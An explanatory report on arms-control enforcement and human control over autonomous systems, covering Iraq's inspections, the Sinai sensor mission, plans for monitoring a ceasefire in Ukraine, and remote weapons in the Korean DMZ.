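# Human control over autonomous systems used to enforce arms control

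## What enforcing arms control involves and what an autonomous weapon is

Arms control means setting limits, agreed or imposed, on the weapons a party may have, deploy or use. It is called disarmament when the party gives weapons up. In 1817 Britain and the United States limited the warships each could keep on the Great Lakes, and governments have since signed more than a hundred agreements on weapons ranging from poison gas to missiles. Many of these depend only on the parties' own interest in keeping them. A few have been backed by armed force, including patrolled strips of land, closed airspace, and inspectors who arrived with bombers within reach.

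People have enforced arms control so far. Weapons now exist that can find and attack a target without further human approval, which raises the question of whether machines could do part of this work under human command. No documented case combines an agreed disarmament regime, an armed machine and a decision to fire made by the machine, so the evidence has to come from cases with one or two of these elements.

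### Detection and response

Verification is finding out whether a party keeps to the limits. Enforcement is any action, up to armed force, taken to stop or reverse a violation. The American strategist Fred Iklé, later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about the gap between the two in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". The debate at the time centered on how to detect violations, especially secret nuclear tests. Iklé answered that "detecting violations is not enough"; *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his answer at length.

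A government thinking of cheating weighs the chance of getting caught and the consequences. Better inspection raises only the chance. Even certain detection will not deter a government that believes it can talk the other side out of responding, or can evade or tolerate the response. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, sorts the possible consequences into four types: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps that restore the position as it would have been without an agreement, and steps that go further.

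Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. Sanctions would sway cautious violators more than bold ones and would be hard to keep up. Restoring the old military balance hardly deters either, since a cheat who escapes notice gains and one who is caught ends up where he began, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". That leaves punishment that makes the violator worse off, but the injured country may be reluctant to impose it. It would have to pay for more arms and accept a sharper arms race, and it may have other policies that seem more important than responding to one violation. The Treaty of Versailles, for example, barred German troops from the Rhineland, but when they marched in openly in March 1936, France and Britain sent no troops to remove them.

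Roberts argues that the reluctance is worse in treaties with many members, because most of them suffer no direct harm from any one violation. For example, Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's weapons.

Iklé had in mind two nuclear superpowers, neither of which could bomb the other into compliance, so he hardly considered armed enforcement against a weaker state. A response can also work without violence. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four long-running violations. Only one, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk built in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, ended peacefully in compliance. The United States demanded its demolition year after year without threatening an attack, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed once he had his own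 reasons to. In the other three cases (Germany after 1919, Iraq and North Korea), they think the threat of military action may have been the most effective pressure available. They chose cases in which a state had cheated, as they acknowledge, so their results don't show how often enforcement fails in general.

### How many agreements have any oversight

Many agreements lack even the means of detection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. At the highest level, an independent body checks compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third they can only consult each other about their concerns. The lowest level, which has none of these arrangements, contains nearly 40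 per cent of the agreements, more than any other level. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the American-Russian nuclear arms treaty New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The analysis took two days, and its categories are loose. Tefera and colleagues include the SALT agreements of the 1970s in the great age of independent inspection, though under SALT each superpower monitored the other with its own satellites. Their percentage is a share of agreements, but in one heading they present it as a share of all regulated weapons, which the data cannot support.

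In *Trust but Quantify*, a companion piece from the same event, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on matters such as how deep inspectors may go and whether a party can delay or refuse a visit. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, scored highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were so many exceptions that Miars and colleagues consider the politics of each negotiation more important than the danger of the weapon. They chose the weights behind the scores themselves. Neither study measured what happens after a violation, so even a treaty ranked first in both might not answer Iklé's question.

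### The forms that armed enforcement has taken

Limits on weapons have been backed by force in five main ways. In a buffer zone, or demilitarised zone, the parties keep their armed forces out of an agreed strip, and somebody patrols it. An exclusion zone bans listed weapons or aircraft from an area under threat of attack; a ban on aircraft is called a no-fly zone. Interdiction at sea stops forbidden cargo in transit. In September 2017, for instance, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, the UN Security Council strengthened its earlier calls on states to intercept suspect ships. Inspections can be backed by a threat to attack or occupy the host country if it obstructs them, as Allied inspections were in Germany after the First World War. Finally, a state can bomb the forbidden facilities.

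Iraq faced all five after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War: a demilitarised strip along the Kuwaiti border, foreign navies stopping ships to enforce sanctions, two no-fly zones, intrusive inspections and, eventually, air strikes.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council made a formal ceasefire with Iraq conditional on disarmament. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would handle the chemical, biological and missile inspections and destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear work. Iraq accepted these terms three days later. On 18 April it submitted its first declaration, which falsely denied that it had any biological or nuclear weapons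 programme.

The inspectors had broad legal rights but no troops. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots in June 1991 to stop them from intercepting vehicles loaded with calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium. On 12 June 1996 the Security Council demanded immediate access to every site the inspectors named, but the chronology lists Iraq turning away another team on 13 June. The Washington Institute wrote that the Council met such challenges with "diminishing vigor". Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, thought the system was unstable from the start because the Council could compel Iraq only through sanctions or a military threat.

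Even so, by January 1999 UNSCOM had destroyed over 38,000 chemical munitions and accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles, weapons that the 1991 air campaign had tried but failed to eliminate.

American, British and, at first, French aircraft enforced no-fly zones that kept Iraqi aircraft out of the north of Iraq from 1991 and out of the south from 1992. The zones were meant to shield Kurds and Shia from their own government, and they limited where Iraq could use weapons it was free to own. No Security Council resolution expressly created the zones, and Roberts describes the United States and Britain in 2001 as enforcing them "essentially unilaterally". Pilots decided whether to shoot, and in 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters by mistake.

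Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998. On 4 November, according to the United Nations, the commission's chairman told the Security Council that he could offer no "level of assurance" about Iraq's compliance. Inspectors left, returned in mid-November after Iraq promised to cooperate, and met new restrictions, which UNSCOM reported on 15 December. The United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox the next day, before anyone had informed the Council. Over four days, strike aircraft flew 218 sorties and dropped some 600 bombs, and the attackers launched more than 425 cruise missiles, according to CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018).

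According to a US Air Force history, the Desert Fox raids seriously damaged Iraq's missile development, but their effect on any chemical, biological or nuclear programme is unclear. The harm to inspections is clearer, because UNSCOM had withdrawn its inspectors before the bombing and, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts, they never went back. A year later the UN Security Council set up a successor, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, when it faced the prospect of invasion. Koch and colleagues judge Desert Fox counterproductive. That seems right, although the loss was smaller than four years without inspection suggests, because Iraq had already left the inspectors so little room to work. For similar cases, Koch and colleagues suggest giving inspectors an armed escort with authority to use force.

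The enforcers were wrong about what weapons Iraq had, although it was in breach. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that virtually all the banned weapons were long gone. Iraq had destroyed most of them in 1991, secretly and without inspectors, which was itself a violation, and had gone on hiding documents and obstructing visits. Saddam Hussein apparently wanted to look dangerous to his neighbours.

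### The strikes on Iran

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had even less of a mandate than those of 1998, when the attackers could cite a ceasefire that the Security Council had tied to disarmament. Israel began the attacks on Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, but it had not asked anyone to use force and has no power to authorise it. The Security Council had not authorised force either.

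Weak verification does not explain the difference. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had one of the four highest scores, 48.82, in the ranking by Miars and colleagues. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again, at the start of a wider war. Whatever the strikes of June 2025 did to Iran's programme, the attackers were enforcing their own judgment of what Iran might have.

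### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The word "autonomous" suggests a machine with a will, and *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a chapter of an online course from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, offers "automation" as a substitute because the subject is which functions people hand over to machines. The cruise missiles used in Desert Fox steered themselves to points that people had chosen, so they fall outside the definition. A remote weapon station, which is a mounted gun or launcher that an operator aims and fires from elsewhere, also falls outside it.

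With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that works this way. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones need a person only at the last step.

With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since about 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. It finds an incoming missile by radar and opens fire, and a sailor has seconds to shut it off.

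Many states and campaigners want a standard they call meaningful human control, under which a person has enough knowledge, time and power to decide on the use of force. Having a person in the loop does not always meet this standard, and the standard does not always require it. According to the course chapter, a machine may fire at incoming munitions with nobody intervening, provided people have set limits of place and time that suit the situation. But a person who approves every strike may control very little. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Tefera and colleagues, relying on an investigation by *Military Times*, say the likely cause was outdated data in Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which still classed the school as a military compound. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software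 was at fault. If the data were outdated, whoever approved the strike was in the loop but did not know that the target was a school.

American policy uses a looser phrase. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the directive leaves some doubt about what is appropriate, especially where jamming is heavy. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to start work on international rules but did not settle whether these will be binding.

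### The Ukrainian test

Guns such as Phalanx already meet the definition, so autonomous weapons exist. It is less certain whether anyone has used one to hunt people. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Kokhanovskyy described a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front, cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked what they found. They sent back no video. According to the account repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

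The story's only named source makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kyiv has not confirmed his account. Nobody watched the drones strike, and on a front under heavy fire, something else could have killed the soldiers and wrecked the truck. Small Wars Journal first described the killings as confirmed, but two months later it published a longer article that qualified this with "if confirmed". The test is plausible, because Ukrainian drones already flew without a constant live link and used software to help with aiming, but the evidence for it is still one man's account. The test also had nothing to do with arms control, since the drones attacked an enemy army in open war and no agreement limited what that army could bring to Chasiv Yar.

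### Three decisions

Armed enforcement of arms control involves three separate decisions, which different people can make. One is whether a violation has occurred. On 15 December 1998, two bodies that had been inspecting Iraq that month for different weapons gave different accounts of its cooperation. UNSCOM reported that Iraqi restrictions had blocked all progress on disarmament, while the IAEA reported that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed.

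Enforcing arms control requires someone to decide whether to use force. The Security Council had set the terms of Iraq's disarmament, but the United States and Britain decided to bomb Iraq without asking for the Council's approval.

Someone or something also has to pick the target. Military planners chose the targets for Desert Fox from intelligence about buildings. Over the no-fly zones, a pilot chose them, with minutes to look. Near Chasiv Yar, software made the choice, if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate. A machine could pick targets while governments keep the decision to use force. Sensors could also come to determine who has broken an agreement, even if people still control every weapon.

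## Sensors that report violations: the Sinai and the plans for Ukraine

In February 1976 American technicians switched on a network of sensors in the Sinai, the Egyptian desert peninsula that borders Israel. Egypt and Israel had fought there in 1973, and both had since agreed to keep their armies out of two mountain passes. The sensors could detect a person or a tank entering the passes. They were unarmed, and people checked what had set them off before reporting a violation. The Sinai is therefore an example of machines helping to verify an agreed limit on arms, but not of armed machines or of a machine deciding to fire.

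### The agreement on the passes

The Giddi and Mitla passes were almost the only way for an army with tanks to cross the middle of the Sinai. Israel had held them since 1967 and would leave only if it could still count on early warning of an attack. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, negotiated a compromise known as Sinai II, which Israel and Egypt signed on 4 September 1975. Israel withdrew east of the passes, and a UN force of about 4,000 troops patrolled a buffer zone between the armies. Each country could keep at most 8,000 soldiers, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces in a strip on its side of the zone. UN officers inspected both strips every two weeks.

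Israel did not want to depend on the UN alone, because Egypt had ordered an earlier UN force out of the Sinai just before the 1967 war. The agreement therefore put American civilians in charge of watching the passes. No more than 200 could serve, carrying only small arms for self-defence. They had to report at once if any armed force other than the UN's entered a pass or visibly prepared to. Egypt and Israel could each run a surveillance station in the buffer zone, and American officers at the gates checked that nobody brought in forbidden weapons.

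The US government set up the Sinai Field Mission to do this work, under State Department managers, and hired a Texas company, E-Systems, to run the equipment. The mission monitored 620 square kilometres. Vannoni (1998), in *Sensors in the Sinai*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, puts the number of sensors at 200 to 300. Most were in four fields, one at each end of each pass. Three of the fields had a watch station overlooking them, but the fourth, at the western end of the Giddi pass, had none. In the rush to build, the builders could not find the rocks a survey team had used to mark the site of the main camp, so they put the camp farther east, out of sight of the field. Patrols investigated alarms there until the mission installed a remote-controlled television camera.

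### From alarm to report

The mission began with seismic sensors and added the other types later. The ranges here are Vannoni's.

| Sensor | What set it off | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | Vehicles up to 500 metres away, people up to 50 metres |
| Acoustic | Sound, after three seismic alarms within 20 seconds | Vehicles up to 100 metres away, people up to 30 metres |
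| Magnetic | Moving iron or steel | A medium truck at 15 to 20 metres, a person with a rifle at 3 to 4 metres |
| Strain cable | Pressure on a cable buried under a road | Anything crossing, with a signal that rose with its weight |
| Infrared | Something passing along a road or track | The passage and its direction |

Technicians set the seismic sensors in rows of three at right angles to the road. A heavy vehicle shook the ground far enough from the road to trip all three, so the number of sensors tripped gave a rough idea of a vehicle's weight.

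An activated sensor sent a radio signal to a watch station, where a recorder marked a moving strip of paper. Two E-Systems employees were on duty there around the clock. From the marks, they estimated the number, size, speed and direction of the intruders. They then tried to identify the intruders by sight. They could identify a vehicle up to 20 kilometres away by day with binoculars and a telescope, and up to 5 kilometres away in the dark with a night scope. If they could not identify an intruder, the mission alerted the nearest UN unit, which sent a patrol.

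When the observers thought they had found a violation, they radioed the main camp, where a State Department officer was always on duty. That officer, not the contractor, signed the report, which went by teletype simultaneously to the Israeli government, the Egyptian defence ministry and two UN headquarters. The report could arrive within five minutes of the violation, according to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, an official account based largely on the work of the State Department historian Allen Kitchens. American planners had wanted to send alerts only to the two surveillance stations, but both governments insisted on direct lines.

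In 1978 the mission had a staff of 160, of whom 22 worked for the government and 138 for the contractor E-Systems. Only 34 of the contractors operated the watch stations and tended the sensors. About 104 others cooked, drove, repaired generators and did other support work. The mission cost $21 million to set up, and by January 1980 its total cost had reached $92.7 million.

### Camels, Bedouin and joggers

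The sensors went off about 200 times on an average day. Nearly all the alarms had innocent causes, mostly authorized vehicles. About 6,000 of these drove through the fields each month. Low-flying aircraft, earth tremors and jogging UN soldiers also set off the sensors. Rodents attracted by dried sweat gnawed the electrical connectors until the technicians began wearing gloves.

Camels were harder to deal with. In Torgerson's December 1976 newspaper report, *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, a mission official said that operators could recognise a camel by its speed, which they read from the spacing of the marks on the recording paper. Vannoni is less confident, writing that a grazing camel or a herd of gazelles could produce the same seismic signal as a person on foot.

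A camel usually meant a Bedouin was nearby. The Bedouin followed old routes to water through the passes, and nobody had explained the 1975 agreement to them. In one week of late 1976 the mission counted 30 to 40 Bedouin. Each time, it called the UN's Ghanaian battalion to escort them out, but the Ghanaians had been there only two months and often lost them among the caves. The mission's director, Nicholas Thorne, told Torgerson that his staff never knew who the Bedouin really were and assumed they carried guns. Some did, and one fired a warning shot when Americans tried to move a camel. The Americans left it where it was. Other Bedouin stole the batteries from the television camera to power their own televisions.

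Torgerson found no case in which a Bedouin had attacked anyone. If the sensors had been connected to guns, the people in front of the guns would mostly have been authorised drivers, peacekeepers and herders looking for water.

### Ninety violations

Between February 1976 and January 1980 the mission reported 90 violations, out of what must have been nearly 290,000 alarms. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt. Another 19 were overflights by unidentified aircraft, and two were intrusions by unidentified people. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, all 90 were minor and none suggested hostile intent.

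Even with honest operators, the placement of the sensors affected which side got caught, so the 67 to two split is weaker evidence about the two countries' conduct than it seems. The eastern sensor fields lay right against the Israeli line, so an Israeli jeep that strayed over it set off an alarm almost at once. The western edge of the monitored area was about eight kilometres from the Egyptian line, so an Egyptian jeep could trespass a long way without the mission knowing. Before the system opened, Israel had asked the Americans to move the western fields farther west, but they refused because the agreement did not provide for it.

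The count also leaves out whatever the mission missed. Owen Roberts, who became its deputy director in June 1976, gave one example in ADST's *Sinai Reader*, a collection of interviews with American diplomats. Israel had hidden illegal weapons at its surveillance station before the Americans arrived, in case the agreement failed, and he learned of them only much later. The sensors detected movement on the approach roads, so they could not reveal weapons already inside the station.

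### Why both sides accepted the reports

The mission could not punish anyone. Its role, according to the official account, was "not to enforce the rules", which was the job of the UN force. A false alarm might waste a patrol's time, but it could not kill anyone. The technology was also easy to accept. The sensors were unclassified, some were of a kind used in Vietnam, and they sent their signals unencrypted. Vannoni thinks a more advanced system would have made both countries suspect it of spying on them.

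Sending everyone the same report at the same time also mattered, because military jets could reach either capital in minutes. The UN's observers were much slower. Owen Roberts recalled that their five national contingents often gave conflicting accounts of the same aircraft, so their commander might need two or three days to decide what had flown over.

A joint commission of Egypt and Israel, under a UN chairman, handled disputes. It met in the buffer zone about once a month, or within 24 hours if either country asked. It could seek agreement but could not impose a ruling. E-Systems kept the paper strips for as long as an incident remained open. Vannoni reports that the commission settled every violation easily, even though Israel, according to Owen Roberts, almost never admitted to one.

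The system could also help show that a suspected violation had not happened. One night an Israeli major called to say that three Egyptian helicopters were in the buffer zone and that his unit would shoot them down if the Americans did not get them out. None of the sensors had gone off, though the rotors would have tripped many of them. Observers at a watch station then spotted blinking red lights about 50 kilometres away, over the Suez Canal. The mission asked the Israeli surveillance station, which had been watching the same lights, to tell Tel Aviv, and the incident ended there.

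Once, the Americans did more than report. An officer at the gate of the Israeli station saw a bazooka, a shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon, in the back of a food truck. The station's commander denied it and produced a length of tubing that he said was a practice model. The officer was a former Marine who had stood about a metre from the weapon, and the mission believed him. It closed the gate on a Friday afternoon, when about 100 Israelis were due to go home for the Sabbath, and persuaded UN troops to hold up their replacements. An Israeli major threatened to send in armour, but at dusk the commander handed over the bazooka.

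The agreement gave the mission no clear right to close the gate. Thorne approved the closure but did not ask Washington, because he expected officials there to say no. This account comes from ADST's interview with Owen Roberts, who ran the operation that day and was proud of it. If Roberts remembered it correctly, the mission enforced the agreement without weapons, acting on what one man had seen rather than on sensor data.

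It is hard to say how much the sensors contributed to the mission's success. Congress's auditors visited in 1977 and concluded that surveillance and reporting mattered less than the presence of Americans between the two armies. The Defense Department had advised from the start that the sensors could run with far fewer people and no watch stations, but officials wanted the Americans to be visible. General Ensio Siilasvuo, who had commanded the UN force, thought the mission added very little security, but Vannoni replies that it covered the ground that mattered most.

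Egypt and Israel also wanted the agreement to last. They signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and the mission shut down the sensors in the passes on 25 January 1980, when Israeli troops left the area. After that its staff inspected bases and made survey flights until April 1982, when a new multinational force took over. Neither country tried to send an army through the passes, so nobody found out how either would have responded to a report that threatened its plans.

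### Ground sensors in later peacekeeping

Other missions rarely copied the system. Eighteen years after it closed, *Sensors for Peace* (Altmann, Fisher and colleagues, 1998) found only one important precedent for international peacekeeping with ground sensors, the Sinai.

Dorn (2011), in *Unattended ground sensors*, summarises 114 replies to a 1995 survey of peacekeepers and defence officials. Ninety per cent of respondents thought ground sensors useful in principle, but only 27 per cent had ever worked with them, mostly outside peacekeeping. Sixty-eight per cent expected sensors to make a mission more efficient, though some respondents worried that it would need extra troops to guard the equipment and answer the alarms. Respondents would tolerate one false alarm a day but not five. They had chosen to reply and nearly all were soldiers, so the figures are weak evidence of whether governments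 in a conflict would accept the sensors. Forty per cent wanted to hide the sensors, which would have removed much of what made the Sinai system acceptable.

In 2011, Dorn still described the use of ground sensors in UN operations as very limited. UN missions have adopted other machines, notably unarmed surveillance drones, which flew over eastern Congo from December 2013. The multinational force in the Sinai, which is independent of the UN, went back to human observers. By 2021 it was monitoring largely from crewed aircraft, according to *UAVs and the Abraham Accords* (Orion, 2021). Egypt had allowed it to use remote cameras since 2015, but for protecting the force's own troops rather than for monitoring. Orion proposed replacing the aircraft with drones, which he considered safer and cheaper, but acknowledged that Egypt had long resisted new technology there, partly because it feared spying.

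### The monitoring plan for Ukraine

In January 2026 a much larger version of the idea came up in talks on ending the war in Ukraine. According to Digi24, the Financial Times reported that the United States would lead an uncrewed system of sensors, drones and satellites to watch a ceasefire line and establish which side was to blame for an attack. ANSA's report *Ucrania* adds that the system would track the line in real time and need fewer observers on the ground. A statement drafted for a meeting of Ukraine's supporters in Paris on 6 January promised "continuous" and "reliable" monitoring led by the United States, with other countries taking part.

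The interest in assigning blame came from earlier monitoring in eastern Ukraine. After Russia's first invasion in 2014, international monitors there logged ceasefire violations almost daily but generally did not say who was responsible. Each side accused the other, and the shooting continued.

Officials at the January talks still disagreed about how to characterise possible violations, and better sensors will not settle that disagreement. A drone can film a shell landing, but someone must decide beforehand whether returning fire, digging a trench or flying the drone itself counts as a breach. In the Sinai the rule was simple because no army was supposed to be in the passes. A front of more than 1,000 kilometres, with troops dug in on both sides, will need far more rules, and a finding of blame could have graver consequences than a meeting of a joint commission. It is also unclear from the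 published accounts whether people or software would make that finding.

Russia was not part of the Paris talks, but Russian, Ukrainian and American officers later wrote a document on how to monitor a ceasefire. The Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia described the document in UNN's *Ukraine, the US and Russia have developed a ceasefire mechanism*. The parties tested some of its methods during a humanitarian mission at Oleshky, in southern Ukraine, where both sides' drones watched a local truce and representatives of all three countries were present. They did not have enough time to test the whole procedure, and Ukraine wants to do so on the next such mission.

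At the start of December 2026, the American-led system is still a plan, and there is no lasting ceasefire for it to monitor. In mid-October both sides were still shooting after President Trump had declared a ceasefire, according to ABC News' *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support* (2026). But The Counteroffensive's *New evidence* reports that October had the longest uninterrupted ceasefire since 2022. It did not last, and in mid-November President Zelenskyy said that Russia had launched more than 2,300 drones in a week, according to Associated Press' *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026).

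The restrictions in that headline are also relevant to the plan. Starshield is the military version of the Starlink satellite network. Zelenskyy complained that limits on its use were cutting Ukrainian interceptor drones off from their pilots. Its American operator, SpaceX, apparently set those limits. In 1977 Congress's auditors found that the United States was the only country that both Egypt and Israel trusted to run the sensors. Ukraine now has reason to wonder whether an American-led system would stay switched on, and Russia has reason to distrust the United States because it has armed Ukraine.

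Soldiers would handle any armed response separately. Britain and France are preparing a European force to enter Ukraine after a ceasefire, and it could return fire if Russian forces attacked it, according to UNITED24 Media's *European Peacekeepers Could Return Fire Against Russian Forces in Ukraine After Ceasefire*. Its planners expect little or no American support and are avoiding American technology, according to Enikos' *Ευρωπαϊκή ειρηνευτική δύναμη στην Ουκρανία*, which relays a Guardian report. The Sinai mission offers them little guidance on using force, because the Americans there planned to leave if fighting resumed. By April 1977, after regular rehearsals, the mission could evacuate its staff about 40 minutes after receiving the order.

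## Weapons and sabotage carried out by machines: Korea, Gaza and Natanz

The sensors in the Sinai could not hurt anyone, but in Korea and Gaza, armies have added remotely operated guns to their sensors and cameras. As far as anyone has shown, people controlled every shot from these guns. The clearest case of a machine acting alone is therefore at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where a computer program damaged centrifuges with no operator directing it.

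### Guns and cameras in the Korean zone

The Korean Demilitarised Zone, 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953. The United Nations Command, under an American general, supervises the armistice from the southern side. Despite the zone's name, both Koreas keep guard posts inside it. In 2018 they agreed to remove some, leaving about 50 on the southern side and 150 on the northern, but most of those removed are now back, according to Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. South Korea also has outposts along a fence at the zone's southern edge.

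South Korea has introduced two kinds of remote weapon station into the demilitarised zone, a 40-millimetre grenade launcher and a heavy machine gun, according to *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026). Michael Bosack, who used to negotiate with the North Korean army as deputy secretary of the UN Command's armistice commission, writes that thousands of cameras watch the zone and that South Korea's army has begun to use AI software to recognise what they show. In January 2024 South Korea's arms procurement agency announced such software for the eastern outposts. It was supposed to tell people from animals and prevent false alarms, according to KBS World's *Seúl refuerza frontera intercoreana mediante IA*.

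The main reason for the machines is a shortage of soldiers. South Korea's active forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The defence ministry wants to cut troops at frontline posts from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and keep most of the rest at rear bases. Critics doubt that technology can fully make up for the loss, as Yun (2026) reports in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*.

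Bosack describes a government plan with three phases. In the first, drones, ground robots and remote weapon stations join the soldiers already in the zone. The army is considering armed drones for this phase. In the second, fewer soldiers stay, and operators at a rear hub control the machines. In the third, the machines run autonomously, and people step in only to deal with incidents or problems.

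It is unclear whether a gun could fire by itself in the third phase. In *Defense Innovation 4.0*, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense lists the stages as remote control, a trial of automation, and then wider semi-automation and full automation. But the list covers combat robots throughout the armed forces and does not specify which functions the ministry would automate. The machines would resemble the Sinai system with guns added if they only detected movement and alerted a person, but they would be autonomous weapons if they could fire before anyone intervened.

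The more detailed plans still refer to remote control. Asia Economy describes one guard post, due for completion in 2029, that will have no soldiers in peacetime. Cameras, laser sensors and radar that can see through foliage will watch the area around the clock, and remote weapon stations will respond to enemy movement. In October 2026 the army told parliament that it would finish an AI system for controlling border operations by 2033. It also wants attack drones and fixed, remotely controlled weapons, according to VOA's *한국 육군, GOP 경비여단 창설 계획. 최전방 경계작전 일원화 위해*.

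South Korea's army chief of staff, Kim Kyu-ha, favours sending machines into the Demilitarized Zone but expects it to take time. After a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers there in September 2026, he told the American commander in Korea that robots and drones should go in instead of soldiers. Bahk (2026) reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* that Kim also warned that a machine might stray across the Military Demarcation Line, the boundary down the middle of the zone.

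### A remote gun that failed to fire

At 7:41 in the morning on 3 May 2020, four heavy machine-gun bullets from a North Korean guard post hit the wall of a South Korean one. According to a timeline that Yang, a reporter for Asia Economy, later published based on military officials' accounts, soldiers found the first three bullet marks at 7:51. Five minutes later their battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered them to fire back. They tried to use a K-6 heavy machine gun that they could fire from a control room, out of the line of fire, but its firing pin had broken and three attempts to fix the gun failed.

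At 8:13 the regimental commander, who was watching by video, told them to use a lighter machine gun, and they fired 15 rounds at the North Korean post. Five minutes later the division commander ordered them to fire 15 more from a K-6, this time by hand.

The UN Command found that both sides had violated the armistice, the North by shooting and the South by shooting back. It could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired on purpose, and North Korea gave no formal answer to its request for information (United Nations Command, 2020). South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the North's shots were an accident, but the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* called them a provocation.

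Officers at three levels of command made the decision to shoot, and the remote gun had no part in it. The gun's failure delayed South Korea's return fire by about ten minutes, with no reported harm. A gun set to return fire automatically might have fired within seconds, before anyone had found a bullet mark or considered that the shots might be accidental. Since the UN Command counted the slow response as a violation, it would presumably have counted a fast one too.

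### Bosack's dilemmas and recommendations

Bosack thinks the South Korean plan does not directly address what he calls the legal, moral, technological, practical and security dilemmas. He offers a recommendation for each.

The legal dilemma arises because the armistice has no provisions on uncrewed systems. Some people read such an agreement as allowing anything it does not forbid (a negative list), while others read it as forbidding anything it does not provide for (a positive list). South Korea could therefore send in a patrol robot in good faith and North Korea could call it a breach. The two governments have discussed drones around the zone only once, when they negotiated their 2018 military agreement. The agreement banned drones within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line in the west and 15 kilometres in the east. Both sides have abandoned it, and each has since accused the other of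 sending drones across.

Bosack recommends that, before deploying any machines, the parties write into their agreement which ones they may use, where, for what purpose and under whose oversight. That is good advice for a new zone, such as one in Ukraine. In Korea, it depends on North Korea, which would not discuss a shooting with the UN Command. South Korea could still agree on rules with the UN Command, and Kim says the two are studying safe ways to use the machines, but those rules would not bind the North.

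The moral dilemma is partly that software may misread people, for instance by mistaking a North Korean soldier's axe for a gun, and partly whether a machine should use force without a person's approval. Bosack would keep a human in the loop for every system that can use force. He would let fixed surveillance equipment run by itself but keep anything armed or mobile under direct human control. If South Korea followed this advice, the third phase of its plan could not include guns, or even patrol robots.

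Armies buy machines to find and destroy targets, but monitoring a truce requires reliability and restraint. No commercial product is designed for this kind of terrain either. Bosack recommends buying or adapting equipment specifically for truce monitoring.

The practical dilemma covers ordinary faults. A robot that loses its link may cross the boundary, and a gun may fire unintentionally. Worse, it may become what Bosack calls a runaway gun, which keeps firing after the operator releases the trigger until it runs out of ammunition or someone cuts off the supply. At a guard post without soldiers, nobody would be there to cut it off. Bosack wants training, maintenance and clear procedures before any deployment, and he thinks political pressure to show off the new systems has shortened testing.

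Finally, in a security dilemma, one side's new machines lead the other to deploy its own, which leaves both less safe. Bosack recommends that each side announce what it is using and why, and then use it predictably. Governments can do this without revealing technical secrets, though a hostile neighbour may not believe the announcement.

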